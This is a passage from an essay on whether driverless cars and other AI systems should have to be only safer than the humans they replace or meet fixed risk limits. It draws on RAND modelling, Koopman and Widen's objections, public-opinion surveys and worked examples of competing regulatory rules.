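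A company's voluntary policy can't override its legal duties, so a company that relaxed a safeguard because of a competitor would still have to check whether the law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic both deal with legal requirements in documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026), for example, explains how the company's practices align with the EU code and Californian law.

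## Should safety duties depend on added risk at all?

A relative safety duty requires a new system to be no more dangerous than whatever it replaces, while an absolute duty requires it to stay below a fixed level of risk. The strongest argument for relative duties is that a stricter absolute limit can leave more dangerous humans doing the work. Suppose the taxi drivers in one region kill ten people a year, and a driverless fleet doing the same work would kill six. If the regulator allows at most five deaths a year, it will reject the fleet, and four more people will die each year than if it had approved the fleet.

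The strict rule might still save lives later by pushing the manufacturer to improve. If the manufacturer gets down to five deaths after a year's delay, the rule then saves one life a year and takes four years to make up for the delay. If the manufacturer would have made the same improvement anyway, the rule never makes up for it. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* concludes that people should have to justify caution as well as risk.

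This argument is much weaker where AI adds to a danger instead of replacing one. A regulator that holds back a language model because it would help criminals doesn't leave a more dangerous system in its place. People do lose the model's benefits, which could include lives saved through medical research, but the regulator then has to weigh benefits against harms instead of picking the smaller of two harms.

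### What waiting for safer cars could cost

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, estimates the harm from delaying the sale of driverless cars. It compares allowing sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a simple model that adds up the deaths caused each year by human drivers and driverless cars, then compares the total with that of a future without driverless cars. Users supply the inputs, which the model does not predict. These include how much people will travel, how quickly they will adopt driverless cars, how fast both kinds of car will become safer, and whether owners can upgrade old driverless cars.

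Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Year they reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

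Releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over 15 years than waiting in nearly all the futures considered, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting never saved more lives, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

These results are less surprising given that the cars are safer than people from the first day. Every mile they take over is a gain, so waiting can save more lives only if early release makes later years worse. Most of the extra lives saved come from starting adoption 20 years sooner, rather than from faster learning. In the early-release example, the cars become 90% safer by 2035, only about five years before the nearly perfect cars in the other example go on sale.

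Kalra and Groves found that the two policies could lead to similar numbers of deaths if cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. Waymo's record suggests it may be possible. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, after driving less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. The record covers only a few cities and provides little evidence about deaths, but it weakens the claim that cars must go on general sale before they can become much safer. It doesn't affect the main argument, that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while everyone waits for safer cars.

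A bigger problem is that nobody could have known in 2020, or could know today, that a car causes 10% fewer deaths per mile. Showing this would take about 51 billion miles by the method used earlier for a 20% improvement, or 245 years at Waymo's current pace. If a regulator approved the cars on weaker evidence and they turned out to be 10% more dangerous, they would add about 200 deaths a year while driving 5% of American miles, instead of preventing 200.

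Early release could also backfire. Kalra told RAND that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and that the right answer probably lies between the two policies. Suppose a backlash meant that driverless cars saved nobody before 2070, and late release carried no such danger. Early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. So far, serious crashes have helped to end individual programmes, such as Cruise's, while other companies carried on.

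RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded the robotics company Nuro and had worked on Google's driverless cars, and said that neither he nor those companies influenced the report.

### Objections to relative duties

#### The people harmed may not be the people saved

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) quotes Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives, but pedestrians face more danger so that occupants can be safer. The paper also cites a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission, which recommends that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

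A defender of relative duties can answer that the present distribution of risk is also unfair. Human drivers already kill pedestrians who get nothing from the trip, and a regulator that rejects the new car chooses the deaths of 1,000 occupants over the deaths of 100 pedestrians. This reply is strong when the numbers are so lopsided, but weaker when the manufacturer could protect the pedestrians too, for instance by making the car slow down near them.

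A rule that protects every group separately is also hard to apply, because testing many groups produces false alarms. Waymo's researchers sorted crashes into eleven types. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in all eleven, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing an increase. If the tests are independent, there is a 43% chance that at least one will do so. A regulator could avoid most of these errors by investigating an apparent increase before acting, or by forbidding only large increases.

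#### An average can hide a pattern

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all others overnight and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen. The example is meant to show that few people would call the result safe, even though it saves 30,000 lives a year.

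He calls such patterns "risk hot spots". Real examples are much smaller, such as cars driving into floodwater or passing stopped school buses. Human drivers have hot spots as well, and the industry often points out that computers don't drive drunk. But a company that knows about a software fault can repair it in every car, and no similar fix exists for drunk driving. The company therefore has a duty to repair the fault even if its cars are already safer overall than human drivers.

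Until the repair is ready, keeping the cars away from school buses, or away from schools at certain hours, would usually be better than stopping the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet prevents 60 injuries a year but causes three near school buses. Stopping it for four months would avoid one injury but allow about 20 that the fleet would have prevented.

Comparisons with an average can also lead people to credit the wrong technology. Koopman and Widen describe a car whose automatic brakes prevent many crashes and whose self-driving software causes some. The car is safer overall than the average human-driven car, so the software looks safe, but the owner would be safer with the brakes on and the software off. They call this a "risk subsidy". In one analysis they cite, early users of a driver-assistance feature had about 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, though the cars still did much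 better than the American average. Using the same car with a person driving as the baseline would fix this problem.

#### One fault can strike a whole fleet

Koopman and Widen note that when every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, they can all learn from one car's mistake, but a single mistake can also affect them all.

A relative rule can account for the danger of a rare, large failure if somebody estimates it. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars normally prevents 500 deaths a year, but each year there is a 1% chance of an update that kills 2,000 people. The expected loss is 20 deaths a year, so the fleet still saves 480 lives a year on average. However, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without such an update, and the crash record from those years would contain no evidence of the danger.

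Suppose the company could install each update on 1% of its cars first and watch them for a week. A disaster would then kill about 20 people instead of 2,000. This precaution is cheap and obviously worthwhile, but a rule that the fleet only has to be safer than human drivers would not require it, because the fleet already is.

#### Rare catastrophes don't show up in averages

This difficulty is worse for systems that could do far more damage than a car. For example, human operators of a power grid might cause accidents that kill ten people a year. An AI system might cause accidents that kill only four, but also have a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of causing a collapse that kills 50,000. The risk of collapse adds 25 expected deaths a year, for a total of 29, so the AI system is almost three times as dangerous as the people. Yet there is a 99% chance that no collapse would happen in the first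 20 years, and in that case recorded deaths would be 60% lower than with human operators.

Analysts who calculated marginal risk correctly would include the collapse and reject the system, so the objection is to comparisons that use only past records. But once analysts have to estimate the chance of a collapse from engineering studies or expert opinion, the human baseline of ten deaths is of little use. A direct limit on the chance of catastrophe is simpler, and it doesn't loosen if the human operators get worse. It also suits people who think that 50,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years, because a society may not recover from so many sudden deaths.

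#### A good record does not excuse negligence

Koopman and the law professor Widen start from how courts treat people. A court asks whether a driver was careless on a particular occasion. They say that even saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide. If someone drives through a red light and kills a pedestrian, 40 years of safe driving may reduce the sentence but won't remove the guilt.

A driverless car does the same job as a human driver, on the same streets. Koopman and Widen therefore want courts to ask whether the car's behaviour would have been negligent in a human driver and, if so, to hold the manufacturer responsible. Under their proposal, if a fleet halves road deaths but one of its cars runs a red light and kills someone, the victim's family should be able to win their case without proving a flaw in the software's design. American law has not settled who, if anyone, is negligent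 when a computer is driving.

They also want to stop companies from shifting blame to the nearest person. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its backup driver was reportedly looking at a phone. Investigators found that the driver wasn't paying attention and that Uber's safety culture had serious deficiencies. The driver received probation after a plea deal. Uber settled with the victim's family and faced no criminal charge.

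This argument mostly concerns what happens after a crash, so it is compatible with a relative rule about which cars may drive. A regulator can license a fleet because it reduces deaths, and a court can still make the manufacturer pay for a negligent crash. A relative rule doesn't require a company to keep improving once its cars are safer than human drivers, but liability would still give it a reason to, because it would pay for each negligent crash. If manufacturers also had to pay for crashes that no careful driver could have avoided, though, they would bear costs that human drivers don't, and safer cars might spread more slowly.

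Koopman goes further and would make careful driving a condition of deployment, so that no car behaves in ways for which a person could lose their driving licence. This standard needs some allowance for fleet size. If a careful person runs a red light once in 100,000 miles, an equally careful fleet that drives 4 million miles a week will run 40 in that week, enough for a person to lose their licence at once. The fair test is the number of violations per mile, although a fleet that keeps making the same mistake is much less excusable than 40 drivers who each make it once.

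Koopman also rejects the reverse argument, that a crash shouldn't count against a driverless car if someone else was legally to blame. If another driver runs a red light and the driverless car has time to stop but doesn't, the car didn't avoid a crash that a good driver would have.

#### People may be too dangerous a standard

Streetsblog USA calls "safer than humans" an "unlivable standard" and reports that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. Using human driving as the baseline can make a very high number of deaths seem normal.

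Blocking a slightly safer car does nothing about this, because the human drivers stay on the road. The objection matters more when a city can choose between driverless taxis and better buses. Suppose the taxis are twice as safe as human-driven cars, which are ten times as dangerous as buses. Counting only the people on board, the taxis would increase deaths if more than about 56% of their passenger miles came from buses rather than cars. A comparison with human drivers alone would miss this, so Koopman prefers to count harm per person in the population instead of per mile.

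A reader of Koopman's article pointed out that some people will use driverless taxis for trips they could not otherwise make. Those trips add danger, but they also have value. A strictly enforced limit of 40 miles per hour on interstate highways would save lives, but few Americans would accept it.

### How much safer does the public want driverless cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people in China whether various death rates from cars were acceptable. One group judged the rates for human-driven cars, and another judged the same rates for driverless cars. Driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars for as many people to accept them. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

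Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. The ratio for deaths was 5.5 there and 4.7 in China, but the Chinese figure comes from the same respondents as before, so only the Korean result is new. People were less demanding about minor harm, with a ratio of 3.5 for property damage in both countries.

The respondents also rejected the risk they already live with. Half of the Koreans would accept a yearly death rate from human-driven cars of about 1 in 100,000, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half the respondents would accept. People may therefore tolerate a risk they call unacceptable so that they can travel.

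*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) surveyed 4,566 Americans in three studies. In the first, only 11% said they would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver, partly because people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The second study let people say they were worse than average, which the first had not, and the median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

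In the third study, the researchers told half of the participants about this bias. Those participants' ratings of their own driving fell by about 12 percentage points, and they became less demanding of human taxi drivers but not significantly less demanding of driverless cars. On average, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

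More recent polls show the same reluctance. In May, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 American adults whether a driverless car or one driven by an average person was safer, and 61% chose the human-driven car while 11% chose the driverless one. In an earlier poll of 1,002 adults, 78% said they would pick a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal (YouGov, 2025). Very few of these opinions come from experience. In a February survey, 5% of Americans said they had ridden in a driverless car (Pew Research Center, 2026).

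Researchers may also be asking one-sided questions. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) observes that researchers usually ask people how dangerous they find driverless cars, but seldom how dangerous they find the human drivers around them. It cites a study in which pedestrians and cyclists had a better opinion of driverless cars than regular drivers did.

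#### Should regulators follow these preferences?

Many of the surveys ask whether people would ride in a driverless car. Someone who wouldn't can take another taxi, so they don't need a law to protect them, and their refusal isn't a good reason to stop other people from riding. Shariff and colleagues write that "public attitudes are, of course, not public policy" and warn policymakers against adopting the public's less rational biases. A regulator who required a car to be safer than most people believe their own driving to be would base a rule that affects who lives on a mistake about driving skill.

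Pedestrians and cyclists can't opt out of sharing the streets with self-driving cars, so they have a reasonable claim to some influence over which risks a company may impose on them, even if the company's statistics are right. In a survey by the University of Texas at Austin, three in four Americans said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport. A city could let residents decide where the cars may drive at first, what companies must disclose and how much protection to give particular groups. It could do so without accepting residents' estimates of how dangerous the cars are.

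A fourfold or fivefold requirement would not necessarily keep good cars off the road, since Waymo's figures for injury crashes already amount to a 5.6-fold improvement. But a regulator who applied the same requirement to deaths would need at least 1.1 billion miles without a death to confirm a fourfold improvement. The regulator would have to either keep the cars out of service or let them drive those miles before they had passed.

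In a later study of 292 Chinese students, Liu and colleagues found that people accepted less risk from an equally safe driverless car because they trusted it less, rather than because they feared it more. If that is generally true, better evidence and more honest reporting could increase acceptance more than a stricter numerical safety standard.

### Four rules for one car

Koopman proposes setting several limits and requiring a car to meet all of them. For example, it must be no worse than human drivers overall, add no risk for any identifiable group and obey traffic law. A car that meets every limit may go on the road, even if it could be made safer. Koopman admits that this might save somewhat fewer lives at first than a rule based only on total harm. Waymo also considers more than one average. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies twelve criteria before it makes a major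 change to its software, vehicles or service area.

An invented driverless taxi shows how much the choice of rule matters. All the figures are serious injuries per 100 million miles, and the regulator could adopt any of these rules:

- **No worse:** the taxi's rate may not exceed the current rate for human drivers in the same city.
- **Set margin:** its rate must be at least 25% below that of those drivers.
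- **Ceiling:** its rate may not exceed 18 in any city.
- **Combination:** its rate may not exceed the city's human rate in 2026, the ceiling of 18, or one and a half times the rate of the best driverless taxi then operating on similar roads.

In 2026, this taxi is the best available. By 2032, its software hasn't changed, a rival has reached a rate of 8 in the ordinary city, and human drivers there have become more careless.

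| | Human drivers | The taxi | No worse | Set margin | Ceiling | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary city, 2026 | 20 | 16 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| City with careful drivers, 2026 | 14 | 16 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| City with dangerous roads, 2026 | 40 | 22 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ordinary city, 2032 | 24 | 16 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the ordinary city, the set margin excludes a taxi that would reduce injuries by a fifth. The margin does protect against measurement errors, since a taxi that seems 25% safer is less likely to actually be more dangerous. In the city with careful drivers, the ceiling alone allows a taxi that is worse than the drivers it replaces.

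The most harmful mistake occurs in the city with dangerous roads, where the taxi would reduce injuries from 40 to 22 but fails under both the ceiling and the combined rule. Defenders of relative duties warn about this kind of mistake. A sensible combined rule would therefore allow a temporary licence where human driving also exceeds the ceiling, and would set a date by which the taxi must meet the ceiling.

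By 2032 the set margin accepts the same taxi it rejected in 2026, only because people are driving worse. The combination avoids this with its dated baseline, and rejects the taxi because much better technology now exists. But the effect of rejection depends on what replaces the taxi. Injuries rise from 16 to 24 if the regulator bans it and people drive instead, but fall to 8 if the company installs software as good as its rival's. The tightening standard should therefore apply to new vehicles first and give existing ones a deadline for an upgrade. The regulator should also check that the rival's record is reliable and that other companies can realistically match it, or one company's exaggerated figures could shut out everyone else.

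All of these verdicts assume that the regulator knows the true rates. If the taxi has 16 serious injuries in its first 100 million miles, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 26, which includes every limit in the ordinary city. With 160 injuries in a billion miles, the interval would run from about 14 to 19 per 100 million miles. That would show that the taxi is below the human rate of 20, but not that it meets the ceiling of 18 or the margin's limit of 15. So a regulator must also decide who bears the burden of proof, and that decision may affect more cars than the choice of rule.

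For AI models that could help with an attack, the dated baseline would be the tools available in a stated year. The ceiling is harder to apply, because nobody can count pandemics caused by AI the way a city counts injuries. It would have to be a limit on what the model can do, with a margin for error.

### Duties that every rule needs

Some safety duties should apply even to a company whose system adds little risk, because nobody can check how much risk it adds unless the company fulfills them. Incident reporting is the clearest example. If a self-driving fleet's injury crash rate is 20% higher than that of human drivers, but the company reports only 60% of those crashes, the rate will appear to be 28% lower. An absolute limit on the crash rate would also fail if the company could leave out crashes.

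The company also has to report its exposure, such as miles driven, and break both figures down by place and software version. Koopman and Widen complained in January 2024 that companies were withholding crash locations from national reports by claiming they were trade secrets. Without locations, outsiders can't tell whether the danger has moved to a particular neighbourhood.

Crash counts aren't enough to check whether companies meet the limits on negligence and hot spots, because a car that passes a stopped school bus, for example, usually hits nobody. Companies also need to record serious traffic violations and blocked ambulances. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman asks companies to identify everyone their cars put at risk, choose safety measures that matter to each group and publish the results continuously.

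Monitoring has to continue after approval because software, roads and people all change. It is useful only if somebody can act on the results, so the company must be able to restrict or withdraw the system, and the regulator must be able to force it to. Developers can't withdraw open-weight AI models once people have downloaded them, so more of the checking has to come before release.

Somebody must also measure how well the existing process performs, preferably before the AI system replaces it. A company can't be expected to do this for every human driver or hospital, so governments share the duty. A city that stops recording crashes by human drivers in detail once driverless taxis arrive will lose its baseline, and a hospital that switches every patient to AI at once may never find out how well its doctors were doing.
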